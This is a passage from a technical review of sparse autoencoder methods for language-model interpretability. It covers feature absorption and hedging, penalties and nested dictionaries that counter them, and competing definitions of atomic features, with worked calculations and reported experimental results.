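The theory also predicts that autoencoders trained on different texts share the features that are common in both. The test used dictionaries of width 16,384 trained on five collections of texts, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of directions had a match in another collection's dictionary. Similar texts could produce similar directions under any method, so principal component analysis served as a control. At most 15% of its directions matched between collections, and usually about 1% did. The matched latents also tended to fire often on both collections.

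Two dictionaries can share an absorbed direction, and this test could also match an absorbed direction with an atomic one. If a child of strength 1 fully absorbs a perpendicular parent of strength 1, the cosine between the child's old and new directions is 0.71, just above the cut-off of 0.7.

Comparing activations does not solve this. The child's latent fires on the same inputs before and after absorption. In the running example, the parent's latent fires on 25% of inputs before absorption and 20% after, but its activations in the two cases still have a correlation of 0.87. A dictionary whose "starts with S" latent fails to fire on "short" could therefore pass both tests.

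### A general feature that disappears and returns

Peng and colleagues also tested their prediction that a parent lost at intermediate widths returns in larger dictionaries. They used words labelled by their first one or two letters, cities labelled by country and continent, and species labelled by biological rank. For each category, they chose the latent and activation threshold that best classified one half of the data, then calculated the F1 score on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at width 65,536 or 131,072.

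For words that start with "a", the best latent's score fell and then rose as width increased. The table below shows how many words the latents detected for each two-letter beginning. It expresses decoder directions in terms of those at width 131,072, which the researchers use as stand-ins for the true features, or atoms.

| Width | Latent | Main parts of its decoder direction | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
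|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | "a" | 0.91 "a" + 0.11 "as" + 0.08 "ab" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | "a" | 0.92 "a" + 0.10 "ah" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | "ab" | 0.85 "ab" + 0.36 "a" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 131,072 | "a" | "a" | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Such sums of atoms are called molecules. At width 512, one molecule covers the whole family and includes small amounts of the children, which is hedging as defined here. At width 2,048, the latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each contain a large share of "a", and the general latent misses most of those words. Dividing the coefficients gives a δ of about 0.4 for all three, so this is absorption. At the largest width, the general latent again covers all four groups.

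The same account explains some latents that respond to loosely related topics. One latent at width 4,096 fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Its direction is close to a sum of latents that the largest dictionary keeps separate. The sum has 17 terms, some of which may be negative, so it is more complicated than the five-part illustration suggests.

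A decomposition of this kind assumes that the directions at width 131,072 are atomic, so it needs independent support. The angles between the directions provide some support. If two perpendicular children each absorb a share δ of the same parent, the cosine between their directions is δ²/(1 + δ²). Among latents for words that start with "a", the median cosine was 0.144 at width 32,768 and 0.008 at width 131,072. Under this simple model, the shares would be about 0.41 and 0.09.

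A cosine near zero is also evidence against adding codes, because they would tilt all the children away from the parent and so toward one another. But this argument assumes that the network's own feature directions are perpendicular, which may not be true.

The largest Gemini dictionary also contains many general latents that fire with specific ones. The researchers found 114,762 parent–child pairs, such as "Food" and "Potatoes", in which the parent's latent was usually active when the child's was. Full absorption would have kept the parent's latent inactive in these cases. But the search cannot show how common absorption is, because it finds only pairs in which the parent's latent usually stays active.

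Greater width may not explain the parent's return, because the two widths with the best scores were also the only two with 128 active latents, and the largest Gemini autoencoder trained for twice as many steps as the others. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents too, the dip disappeared. They concluded that too tight a limit on active latents may be the main reason the parent was lost. This fits the calculation for TopK autoencoders, in which absorbing the parent freed a slot for another feature. The check covered five of the nine widths and left out 2,048, so there could still be a narrow dip between the tested widths.

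### Whether the results conflict

The seed experiments are compatible with the claim that many directions persist. Paulo and Belrose found low agreement in dictionaries of 131,000 latents. Peng and colleagues reported a persistence rate of 70% in dictionaries of 4,096 latents, but rates of only 39% and 49% at 32,768. Both groups could be right if common features reproduce reliably and most of the extra latents in a wide dictionary do not.

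Comparisons between dictionaries of different widths seem to conflict more. Leask and colleagues describe latents in larger dictionaries as combinations of simpler parts that resemble latents in smaller ones, while Peng and colleagues describe latents in smaller dictionaries as combinations of latents in a larger one. Both descriptions can apply to the same pair of dictionaries. If D′ = DM⁻¹, then D = D′M, so each dictionary's directions are combinations of the other's.

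Checking which dictionary needs only positive coefficients also cannot establish by itself which dictionary is atomic. An absorbing direction d1 + d2 is a sum of atomic directions, but after codes are added, the atomic direction d2 is itself the sum of d2 − βd1 and βd1.

Chanin and colleagues found less absorption in Gemma Scope when more latents were active, and Peng and colleagues recovered the lost parent feature when they allowed more active latents. Making an autoencoder wider without allowing more active latents could therefore increase absorption, while increasing both could reduce it.

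In Gemma, though, too large a budget makes the first-letter latents worse detectors. Their F1 scores were highest with roughly 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half. With larger budgets, they fired on too many wrong words. The best budget also differed between letters, with rare letters such as Z doing best at the lowest L0. Peng and colleagues chose a separate activation threshold for each latent, which can filter out weak false alarms, so their scores may make large budgets look better than they would if any activation counted as a detection.

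The two sets of experiments also use different kinds of activation. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, whereas the Gemma autoencoders work on each token at an intermediate layer. Peng and colleagues propose testing their predictions on such layers next. They already apply their account to an autoencoder with 34 million latents that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is close to latents for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco.

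Peng and colleagues suggest that these directions are close because they all contain the same general feature, and the sparsity penalty was too strong. If so, even 34 million latents were not enough to separate the general feature from the specific ones. Nobody has tested this by retraining that autoencoder with a weaker penalty, and the neighbouring directions might instead reflect real overlap between the model's own features.

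## Penalties and training methods that favour atomic latents

Several research groups have changed how they train sparse autoencoders so that general latents keep firing when specific ones do. The δ family, in which the child's latent has direction d2 + δd1 and the parent's latent outputs 1 − δ on "short", provides a common test for these changes. δ is positive for absorption, zero for the atomic basis, and negative for adding codes. A new penalty helps only if it is smallest at or near δ = 0 and rises fast enough to outweigh absorption's gain in sparsity.

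### Orthogonality penalties

An absorbed or composed direction overlaps with the directions it contains. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalizes this overlap. At each training step, it divides the latents at random into chunks of 8,192, finds each latent's largest cosine similarity with any other latent in its chunk, squares it, and adds the average of these squares to the loss. For a dictionary of 65,536 latents, which has more than two billion pairs, chunking cuts the number of comparisons to an eighth.

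If the true directions are perpendicular, the cosine between the parent's and child's latents is δ/√(1 + δ²), so the penalty is zero only in the atomic basis. If the true directions have a cosine of c, then

d1·(d2 + δd1) = c + δ,

and the penalty is zero at δ = −c. With c = 0.3, the child's direction becomes d2 − 0.3d1, and the parent's latent outputs 1.3 on joint inputs when it should output 1. In a hierarchy, this does little harm to detection, because the parent's latent still fires on the right inputs. Steering with the child's direction would leave out the part it shares with the parent. The harm is greater for features that also occur apart. If "French text" and "text about cooking" had a cosine of 0.3, the French latent would also fire, at 0.3, on recipes in other languages. If c is negative, the penalty favours partial absorption.

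OrtSAE's penalty also does little to stop codes from being added when the true directions are perpendicular. For each latent, it uses only the largest signed cosine with another latent in the same chunk. In a chunk of thousands, nearly every latent has a positive cosine with at least one other, so a negative cosine between parent and child rarely affects the penalty. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds the squared inner products of all pairs to the loss of a TopK autoencoder. This penalizes both positive and negative overlap, but loses the computational savings of chunking.

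Korznikov and colleagues trained their autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with 65,536 latents. On layer 12 of Gemma, with an average of 70 active latents, the penalty reduced absorption by 65% compared with a batch TopK autoencoder. The table gives their results for layer 20 of both models at the same sparsity, including those for a nested, or Matryoshka, autoencoder (explained below). The last column is the share of variance in the decoder directions that a meta-SAE could explain.

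| Model | Autoencoder | Variance explained | Absorption rate | Explained by meta-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Batch TopK | 84.3% | 0.220 | 49.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | OrtSAE | 83.6% | 0.095 | 34.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | 81.1% | 0.015 | 34.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Batch TopK | 76.9% | 0.148 | 46.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | OrtSAE | 76.2% | 0.070 | 31.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Matryoshka | 72.2% | 0.022 | 32.3% |

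The absorption rates are better evidence than the last column. A meta-SAE finds directions that several latents share, and the penalty trains the autoencoder to have fewer of them, so that column would probably improve even if the latents matched the network's features no better.

In one example, OrtSAE does appear to undo absorption. The batch TopK autoencoder had a latent that fired only on the word "Queen". Its direction was close to a sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for titles and royalty in general.

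About half of the absorption on layer 20 remained, possibly because the penalty can act on a given parent and child only when they fall into the same chunk, which happens at only about one step in eight. When Korznikov and colleagues increased the number of chunks from 4 to 64, absorption rose from about 0.15 to 0.20.

A blanket penalty also pushes apart features that should overlap, such as two kinds of fruit. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes an autoencoder for features that are perpendicular across levels of a hierarchy but may overlap within a level. Its encoder selects one latent at a time, subtracts that latent's contribution, and selects the next from what is left. This fits overlapping siblings better but still leaves an incentive to absorb. On "short", a latent for d1 + d2 matches the input better than d1 does and leaves no remainder, so the encoder finishes in one step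 instead of the two that the atomic basis needs.

### Directions that a second autoencoder can rebuild

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, turned the meta-SAE from a diagnostic into part of the training. The main autoencoder and a small meta-SAE train in alternation, ten steps for the first and five for the second. If d̂_i is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of decoder direction d_i, the penalty for latent i is

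p_i = exp(−‖d_i − d̂_i‖²/σ²).

The penalty p_i is close to 1 when the meta-SAE reconstructs latent i's direction accurately and close to 0 when it fails. The constant σ² sets how large the reconstruction error must be before the penalty fades. The main autoencoder's loss includes the average of p_i over all latents, multiplied by a weight λ₂.

To apply the δ test, suppose that many words beginning with S have their own latents and that each absorbs the share δ of "starts with S". The meta-SAE is too small to store every word's own direction, but it can store d1. For a decoder direction of length 1, the remaining squared error is 1/(1 + δ²). With σ² = 1, the penalty per child is then 0.37 at δ = 0 and 0.61 at δ = 1. A negative δ of the same size gives the same penalty, because the children then share the direction −d1, which the meta-SAE can also learn. The method therefore discourages codes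 that add the parent's direction to its children as well as codes that subtract it, at least when many children share a parent. But if the parent has a cosine of c with all its children, the penalty is again lowest at δ = −c.

Levinson tested the method on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents in the main dictionary, 1,800 in the meta-SAE, and 100 million training tokens. To measure co-occurrence, Levinson used the correlation between two latents' on–off patterns, ignoring its sign and averaging over all pairs. The table shows the changes for σ² = 1 relative to an autoencoder trained alone:

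| Penalty weight λ₂ | Co-occurrence | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.8% | +3.5% |
| 0.3 | −7.5% | +9.3% |
| 1.0 | +2.8% | +19.6% |

Levinson chose the middle setting. The effect is larger than chance differences between runs, and training the two autoencoders together without the penalty did not produce it. Levinson says the effect grows steadily with the penalty weight, but at the highest weight co-occurrence rose for all three values of σ² tested. According to Levinson, a heavy penalty fails because it also separates directions whose overlap reflects real structure in the data.

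Lower co-occurrence is poor evidence of atomic latents, because absorption lowers it too. In the running example, the on–off patterns of "starts with S" and "short" have a correlation of 0.40 in the atomic basis. After full absorption, the two latents never fire together and the correlation is −0.11. Composed latents have a similar effect. For French text and cooking, the correlation is 0.19 in the atomic basis, while the three latents of the composed dictionary have an average absolute correlation of 0.09.

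Levinson's second measure is an interpretability score. A language model reads a description of a latent and has to tell a real example of the latent firing from one with the most strongly activating words replaced. The average score rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, though only 51.6% of matched latents improved. The score doesn't measure gaps in a latent's coverage, because it uses examples on which the latent fires. More general caution is also warranted, because Shi and colleagues found that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

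The examples can also be read in two ways. An ordinary autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 9B had one latent for "cookies", while the jointly trained one had separate latents for cookies as food and cookies in web browsers. If the network has no feature for the word itself, joint training has separated two ideas that a single latent had wrongly combined. If it does, joint training has replaced a general latent with more specific ones, which is feature splitting.

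The rest of the Gemma evidence is weak. The interpretability score rose by 8.6% at the setting that had worked best for GPT-2, but that figure comes from about 1,000 latents in autoencoders that had not finished training. Co-occurrence changed only slightly, rising at some settings and falling at others. Levinson did not report an absorption rate for either model.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the reconstruction loss instead. They put the latents in a fixed order and required the first few to reconstruct the input without the rest. If x̂⁽ᵐ⁾ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the loss adds up the errors for several sizes:

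Σ_m ‖x − x̂⁽ᵐ⁾‖².

The largest size is the whole dictionary. Common, general features should end up among the first latents, since those have to explain as much as possible by themselves.

Suppose the parent's latent belongs to an inner dictionary and the child's does not. On "short", the inner reconstruction is (1 − δ)d1, so its squared error is

‖d1 + d2 − (1 − δ)d1‖² = 1 + δ²

when the features are perpendicular. Absorption therefore doubles the inner error on "short", and adding codes raises it by the same amount for the same size of δ. With an L1 penalty of weight λ on the whole code, the total loss is lowest at about δ = λ/2, or 0.05 when λ is 0.1, whereas without the inner loss it was lowest at δ = 1. The angle between the features matters in the same way as before. The inner error becomes 1 + 2cδ + δ², which is smallest at δ = −c.

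The protection against absorption depends on a size boundary between the parent and child latents. If both first appear at the same size, every reconstruction includes both or neither, and absorption does not increase any of the reconstruction errors. Bussmann and colleagues used five sizes on Gemma 2 2B, from 2,048 to 65,536, with more than half of the latents added in the last step. They also tried drawing the sizes at random for each batch, so a boundary could fall between any two latents. This gave similar or slightly worse results on their benchmarks.

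In their toy model, 20 features formed a tree in which a child could occur only with its parent. A standard autoencoder's parent latents did not fire when a child was active, while the nested autoencoder recovered the true directions almost exactly. They found the same contrast in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the general latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A nested dictionary of 25,000 latents had specific latents for both names and a general latent without these gaps.

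On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active latents, the nested autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for batch TopK. It needed an average of one latent per first letter, versus three for batch TopK. In a separate comparison, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the nested decoder directions and 55% in the others, so composition also seems to have fallen, though less sharply.

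The nested autoencoder reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than batch TopK, explaining 70% of the variance against 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the inner reconstructions less weight, or cut the number of sizes from five to three, the language model's predictions from the reconstructed activations improved but absorption increased. Google's Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models nevertheless include a nested loss, according to Bolik and colleagues.

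Zhang and colleagues identify another possible drawback of nesting for autoencoders with an L0 penalty. In their model of a family of features, each child differs from the shared direction by a part of length α. If nesting places the shared direction first, using a child's latent adds λ to the loss and lowers the squared error by α², so the autoencoder stops using the children's latents once λ exceeds α². Without nesting, the threshold is 2α² when two children are active. A nested dictionary would therefore lose specific features at a smaller λ. This result depends on the first latent aligning with the shared direction, which the loss alone does not guarantee.

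The inner dictionaries also show feature hedging because they are narrow. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues measured this effect by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, training it further, and recording how far the old directions moved along the new ones. After they subtracted the movement expected along random directions, the remaining movement was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, a range that includes the smallest size in the Gemma experiment. It did not reach zero at 65,536 latents.

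Hedging and absorption have opposite effects on the parent's encoder, so Chanin and colleagues tried to cancel them out by weighting the inner loss. Their toy model had one parent feature and three child features, and its inner dictionary contained only the parent's latent. A very large weight produced hedging, a weight of zero produced absorption, and 0.25 recovered the true features almost exactly.

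The researchers trained five nested sizes on Gemma 2 2B and set each size's weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger size's weight. A multiple of about 0.75 gave better results than equal weights or no nesting on three measures: feature splitting, probing for concepts with a few latents, and whether switching off one concept's latents leaves other concepts alone. Absorption stayed low. The results are averages over ten random seeds, which makes these differences more credible than differences between single runs. Higher multiples did better on a related test of removing unwanted correlations, and the researchers could not explain why. They also show that one weight per size cannot always balance every feature, since the right weight depends on how often each child feature occurs.

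### Charging for a parent and its children as a group

An ordinary L1 penalty charges for each latent separately, so silencing the parent saves money whenever the child is active. Tree-structured penalties, which are older than sparse autoencoders, change what counts as one item. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, arrange the dictionary in a tree and want a latent to be active only if all its ancestors are. Each latent forms a group with its descendants, and the penalty adds up the norms of the activations in all groups:

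Ω(z) = Σ_g ω_g‖z_g‖.

Here z_g contains the activations in group g, and ω_g is a positive weight. The norm can be the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) or the maximum norm (the largest entry).

For "starts with S" and "short", one group contains both latents and the other contains only the child's latent. If each group containing an active latent added a fixed penalty, "short" would incur two penalties both in the atomic basis and after full absorption. This would remove the L0 saving from absorption but give the atomic basis no advantage.

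For the two norms, set both weights to 1 and weight each activation by the length of its direction, as before. On "short", the activations are 1 − δ and √(1 + δ²). The maximum-norm penalty is

max(1 − δ, √(1 + δ²)) + √(1 + δ²),

which equals 2√(1 + δ²) for positive δ and is lowest at δ = 0. The Euclidean penalty is

√((1 − δ)² + 1 + δ²) + √(1 + δ²),

which is lowest at about δ = 0.31.

| δ | Ordinary L1 cost | Tree penalty, maximum norm | Tree penalty, Euclidean norm |
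|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.41 |
| 0.31 | 1.74 | 2.09 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

Both versions reject full absorption, but only the maximum norm selects the atomic basis. For features of equal strength, it still does so when their directions have a positive cosine, where the orthogonality, decomposability and nested losses all favour adding codes. It does not select the atomic basis when a parent is stronger than its child, because the parent's latent then sets the maximum in the shared group and lowering its activation can reduce the penalty. If the parent is r times as strong as the child, the penalty is lowest at δ = (r² − 1)/(2r), which is 0.42 for r = 1.5 and 0.75 for r = 2.

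The larger obstacle is that someone has to supply the tree. Jenatton and colleagues use wavelets, which have a natural tree, and they also learn dictionaries for image patches and text documents after fixing the tree's shape. Nobody knows that shape for a language model, and it may not be a tree at all. In a tree, any two groups must be either nested or separate, but "short" is both a word that begins with S and an adjective, and neither category contains the other.

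*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds a hierarchy of two levels into the autoencoder and leaves its content to training. One term in its loss pushes the encoder weights of each top-level latent to be perpendicular to the decoder directions of the others. This term would not detect absorption between two such latents, because in the δ family

(d1 − δd2)·(d2 + δd1) = δ − δ = 0

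for every δ. The term has a different purpose, which is to prevent several latents from representing the same thing. The loss also includes the reconstruction error of the top level alone, and that would discourage a child on the lower level from absorbing its parent, as nesting does.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, group activations across inputs instead of across a tree. For each latent, they take the Euclidean norm of its activations over a whole batch and add the norm of the latent with the most similar direction. For "starts with S" and "short", this sum is proportional to

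√(p10 + p11(1 − δ)²) + √(p11(1 + δ²)).

With p10 = 0.20 and p11 = 0.05, the penalty is 0.724 at δ = 0, falls to 0.707 at δ = ⅓, and rises to 0.763 at δ = 1. Like the Euclidean tree penalty, it is higher with full absorption than with none, but lowest with partial absorption.

The best δ gets smaller as the parent occurs alone more often. Let r now be the sum of the parent's squared activations over inputs in the batch without the child, divided by the sum of the child's squared activations over the batch. The sum of norms is lowest when the child takes over a share 1/(1 + √r) of the parent's activation. Jin and colleagues found a median ratio of about 82 among 4,555 absorption pairs in their own autoencoders, which would give a share of 0.10.

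The full penalty multiplies the sum of norms by the squared cosine between the two directions, counting negative cosines as zero. If the true directions are perpendicular, the penalty is zero in the atomic basis. The cosine factor also reintroduces the weaknesses of OrtSAE's penalty, since adding codes incurs no penalty and overlapping features favour a negative δ. Jin and colleagues report less splitting and less absorption, with no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

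### Counting the bits

Another criterion is minimum description length. Under this principle, the best dictionary is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data, counting the bits needed for both the dictionary and the codes. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies the principle to sparse autoencoders.

The dictionary's size matters most for composed latents. In the coloured-shapes example, suppose there are three colours and three shapes, all combinations are equally common, and all strengths equal 1. An efficient record of each input needs log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, whether it uses a colour and a shape or one of nine combinations. Since the codes are equally long, the dictionary with six directions is better than the one with nine because it is smaller.

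The result depends on how efficiently the codes are stored. Recording separately whether each latent is on or off takes 5.51 bits per input with six latents and 4.53 with nine. The nine-latent composed dictionary therefore saves about one bit per input, but it has three more directions to store. At 768 numbers per direction and 8 bits per number, those take 18,432 bits, which the shorter codes offset after about 19,000 inputs. Autoencoders commonly train on hundreds of millions of tokens, so the size of the dictionary would hardly matter.

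A description-length penalty does not prevent absorption, because both dictionaries for "short" have two directions. Recording each latent separately takes 1.10 bits per input in the atomic basis and 1.01 after full absorption. An efficient joint record takes 0.99 bits in both cases, since each code can be computed from the other. If the features varied in strength, the number of bits would also depend on the precision of the activations, but an efficient record would still not generally be shorter at δ = 0.

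### Breaking up co-occurrence in the training text

*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) changes the training data, which the methods so far leave as they are. It randomly replaces 30% of the tokens in the training text with "...", runs the language model on the altered text, and trains the autoencoder on the resulting activations. The aim is to separate features that usually appear together because of their context.

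Masking can separate French from cooking if the model detects the two from different words. It cannot make "short" occur without "starts with S", because any token that is still "short" still begins with S. At most, it could vary the strengths of these two features. That would help if the parent were sometimes much weaker than the child, because this would lower the limit on δ.

The researchers tested masking on nested autoencoders with 4,096 latents, which already absorb little. On the benchmark's scale, a higher score means less absorption:

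| Average number of active latents | Pythia-160M, normal text | Pythia-160M, masked text | Gemma 2 2B, normal text | Gemma 2 2B, masked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| 40 | 91.6 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| 80 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 160 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

Six of the eight scores improved, most clearly in the sparsest autoencoders. The two that fell were already near the top of the scale. The paper does not report variation between random seeds, and SAEBench scores are noisy enough that the smaller differences may not be meaningful. The benchmark also tests first letters, where masking is least expected to help, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. It could be the varied strengths or a general effect of training on noisier data.

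Masking more of the text reduced absorption further but hurt reconstruction. For Pythia with 20 active latents, the variance explained fell from 72.2% without masking to 71.3% with 30% masking and 69.5% with 50%. When tested on different kinds of text, classifiers trained on the latents did slightly better with masking, but classifiers trained directly on the model's activations still did better.

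### Assumptions and costs of each method

| Method | What it assumes | Mixing it counters | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality penalty (Korznikov and colleagues) | True directions are nearly perpendicular | Absorption and composed latents | Slightly worse reconstruction; mixes features whose directions overlap |
| Batch-wide penalty (Jin and colleagues) | Latents with similar directions are redundant | Absorption and splitting | Does not penalize added codes; can mix features whose directions overlap |
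| Decomposability penalty (Levinson) | Atomic directions have few parts in common | Parts shared by many directions, including those from added codes | 9.3% more reconstruction error; a second autoencoder; fails at high weight |
| Nested dictionaries (Bussmann and colleagues) | General features come early, with a boundary before their children | Absorption, added codes and some composition | About 2 points less variance explained; 50% more training time; hedging |
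| Tree penalty with maximum norm (Jenatton and colleagues) | A known tree, with parents no stronger than their children | Absorption | Nobody knows the tree for a language model |
| Description length | Efficient storage of the codes | Composed latents that enlarge the dictionary | No preference against absorption |
| Masked training text (Narayanaswamy and colleagues) | Features co-occur because of context | Mixing of features that context brings together | Up to about 1 point less variance explained at 30% masking; mixed results on Gemma |

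## What could make one basis the atomic one

In a toy model, the atomic basis is the set of directions that the researchers used to generate the data. Nobody generates a language model's activations from such a set, so "atomic" needs another meaning there. Researchers use at least four meanings, often without saying which one they intend.

Three cases illustrate the differences. In the first, two features always occur together and in the same proportion. The second is "starts with S" and its child feature "short". The third is the latent for "Einstein", whose direction a meta-SAE split into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany". In the simplified version used here, the parts are "physicist" and "German", and each also occurs in texts about other people.

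| What makes a direction atomic | Two features always together | "Starts with S" and "short" | "Einstein" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helped generate the activations | Two atoms | Two atoms | Depends on the generator |
| It belongs to the shortest total description | One atom, their sum | A tie | An atom if the pair is common enough |
| No equally efficient dictionary can replace it | One atom, their sum | Leaves the child's direction open | Not an atom if it is exactly the sum of its parts |
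| Later layers read it separately | Depends on the weights | Two atoms, on the evidence so far | Depends on the weights |

### The features that generated the activations

Someone who builds artificial data can declare two features distinct even if they always occur together. An autoencoder that merges them has then made a mistake, but the activations contain no evidence of it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate such features without further assumptions.

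An assumption about the features' strengths can be enough to single out the atomic basis. If both features are always present but either can be far stronger than the other, the data cone fills the whole quadrant except its edges. Any mixing that subtracts one code from the other would then make some codes negative. With two latents and exact reconstruction, the baseline argument applies again, and the atomic basis has the lowest L1 penalty. If the features always occur in a fixed proportion, the data cannot single out the atomic basis.

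For a language model, it isn't clear what "generated" refers to. If it means the causes of the text, the definition can pick out things that the network never uses. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* gives the example of a network that takes two numbers as input. The data all lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as independent. Position along the curve generated the data, and anyone who studied the activations would find the curve, but the network doesn't use the curve in its computation. If "generated" refers to the network's own earlier layers, then the answer depends on the weights as well as the activations.

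Either way, nobody has the list to check against, which is why Nelson and colleagues measure agreement between training runs instead.

### The shortest total description

The atomic basis can be defined as the one that encodes the data in the fewest bits, which doesn't require a hidden list of true features. If two features always occur together in the same proportion, storing one direction for their sum takes half as much space as storing two directions, and each input needs one number instead of two. The sum is therefore the atom under this definition. For "starts with S" and "short", an efficient code is equally long whether or not the "short" direction absorbs "starts with S", so the definition doesn't determine which basis is atomic.

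Whether a separate latent for "Einstein" saves bits depends on how often "physicist" and "German" occur together. Suppose each occurs in 1% of inputs and both occur together in 0.5%, mostly because of Einstein. With two latents, recording separately whether each is on takes 0.162 bits per input. Adding a third latent for the pair reduces this to 0.136 bits. Storing the third latent's direction takes 6,144 bits (768 numbers of 8 bits each), so adding it reduces the total number of bits after about 240,000 inputs.

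A weaker association between two features isn't enough for a third latent to shorten the record. For French text and cooking, adding one lowers both sparsity penalties but lengthens the record slightly, from 1.28 to 1.29 bits per input. The bit count is therefore a stricter test than the penalties for whether to give a pair its own latent.

But the result for "Einstein" also depends on the storage format. If the code exploits the correlation between "physicist" and "German", it needs only 0.136 bits with the original two directions, and the third latent wastes space. The activations don't determine the format, so someone has to choose it.

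### A dictionary that no equally efficient one can replace

Peng and colleagues define atoms by comparing dictionaries. By their uniqueness theorem, if the codes are rich, no other dictionary that reconstructs every input exactly is equally efficient.

Their invented word "sidewalktree" describes a tree beside a sidewalk. Combined with "nosidewalk", which cancels the sidewalk, it can also describe a tree in a field. But a sidewalk without a tree would need a third word, because nonnegative codes can't subtract the tree, whereas "tree" and "sidewalk" cover all three scenes.

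If no tree ever stood apart from a sidewalk, "sidewalktree" would be the atom. Peng and colleagues accept this, noting that two features that always occur together can't be disentangled. What counts as an atom therefore depends on the range of inputs. Their theorem covers every text the network could process, so researchers can look for unusual texts in which one feature of a pair occurs without the other. No such text exists for "short", because the word always begins with S.

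The definition fails here because adding the child's code to the parent's gives an equally efficient alternative. If strengths vary freely enough, the definition still determines which inputs each latent should fire on, which is enough for monitoring. But it doesn't determine the child's direction, which matters for steering. For example, adding d2 − βd1 to the activations would strengthen "short" but also weaken "starts with S".

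If "Einstein" is exactly "physicist" plus "German", and the two parts combine freely with other features, then the parts are atoms and "Einstein" isn't. If the network also represents something specific to Einstein, that feature is a child of both "physicist" and "German", and its direction is again undetermined.

### The directions that later layers read separately

In the discussion of *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an atom is a linear direction with a specific function in the model. The Apollo Research essay *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* similarly distinguishes "features of the activations", which describe the statistics of one layer, from "features of the model", which the model's own computations use. The essay suggests looking for the features of the model by graphing how features at each layer affect those at later layers, and choosing the decomposition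 that makes this graph simplest.

Under this definition, activations alone can't determine which basis is atomic. Two networks can be identical up to some layer and differ afterwards. Later layers might read colour and shape separately in one network, but respond only to whole combinations, such as "blue square", in the other. Both networks produce the same activations at the shared layer, so any method that uses only those activations returns the same dictionary for both and must be wrong about at least one.

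Sparsity doesn't determine which basis is atomic. In a reply to a comment on the essay, the Apollo researchers point out that separate features can be the sparser choice. If three colours and three shapes are present at once, representing them separately takes six active latents, while representing each colour-shape pair present takes nine. But the network might still use the pairs, because they suit its later computations better.

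In another example from the essay, a little information about later layers solves the problem. Ten neurons take a single number as input, and the next layer combines their outputs to approximate its square. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space affects the result, and the activations alone don't show which one. A commenter observed that the gradient of the result with respect to the activations always points along that direction.

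A network's layers are trained together, so its activations probably contain some information about what later layers use. Another commenter argued that this makes a single layer a good place to start. The Apollo researchers agreed that their own argument was not conclusive.

Knowing how later layers read the activations would also remove the ambiguity in the child's direction. If they read "starts with S" as w1·x and "short" as w2·x, the direction for "short" is the one that changes the second reading but not the first. Adding or subtracting any amount of d1 would change the first reading, so both δ and β must be zero. With more features than dimensions, no direction can leave every other reading exactly unchanged, so this works only approximately.

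Chanin and colleagues' experiment on "short" is evidence of this kind. The latent affected the spelling answer through its "starts with S" component, so the model apparently used the letter separately from the word, even though the autoencoder had merged the two.

The other two cases are less clear. When two features always occur together in training, an intervention can show how the network responds to one without the other. But the network was never trained on either feature alone, so the response could be an accident. For "Einstein", one part of the network might read "physicist", another "German", and a third the name itself, perhaps to predict "relativity". All three directions would then meet the definition, and if they were linearly dependent, a mention of Einstein would have no unique code.

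There is a further difficulty if the next step is only a matrix multiplication. For any mixing matrix M,

WDz = (WDM⁻¹)(Mz),

so every basis describes the step equally well. Only a nonlinearity further on, or a preference for few connections, can single one out. The definition therefore still needs some measure of simplicity.

### Evidence from weights

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues looked for the parts of a network in its weights. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces that each read one direction and write another. A second network marks the pieces that matter on each input. Training requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when an adversary wholly or partly removes any combination of the other pieces.

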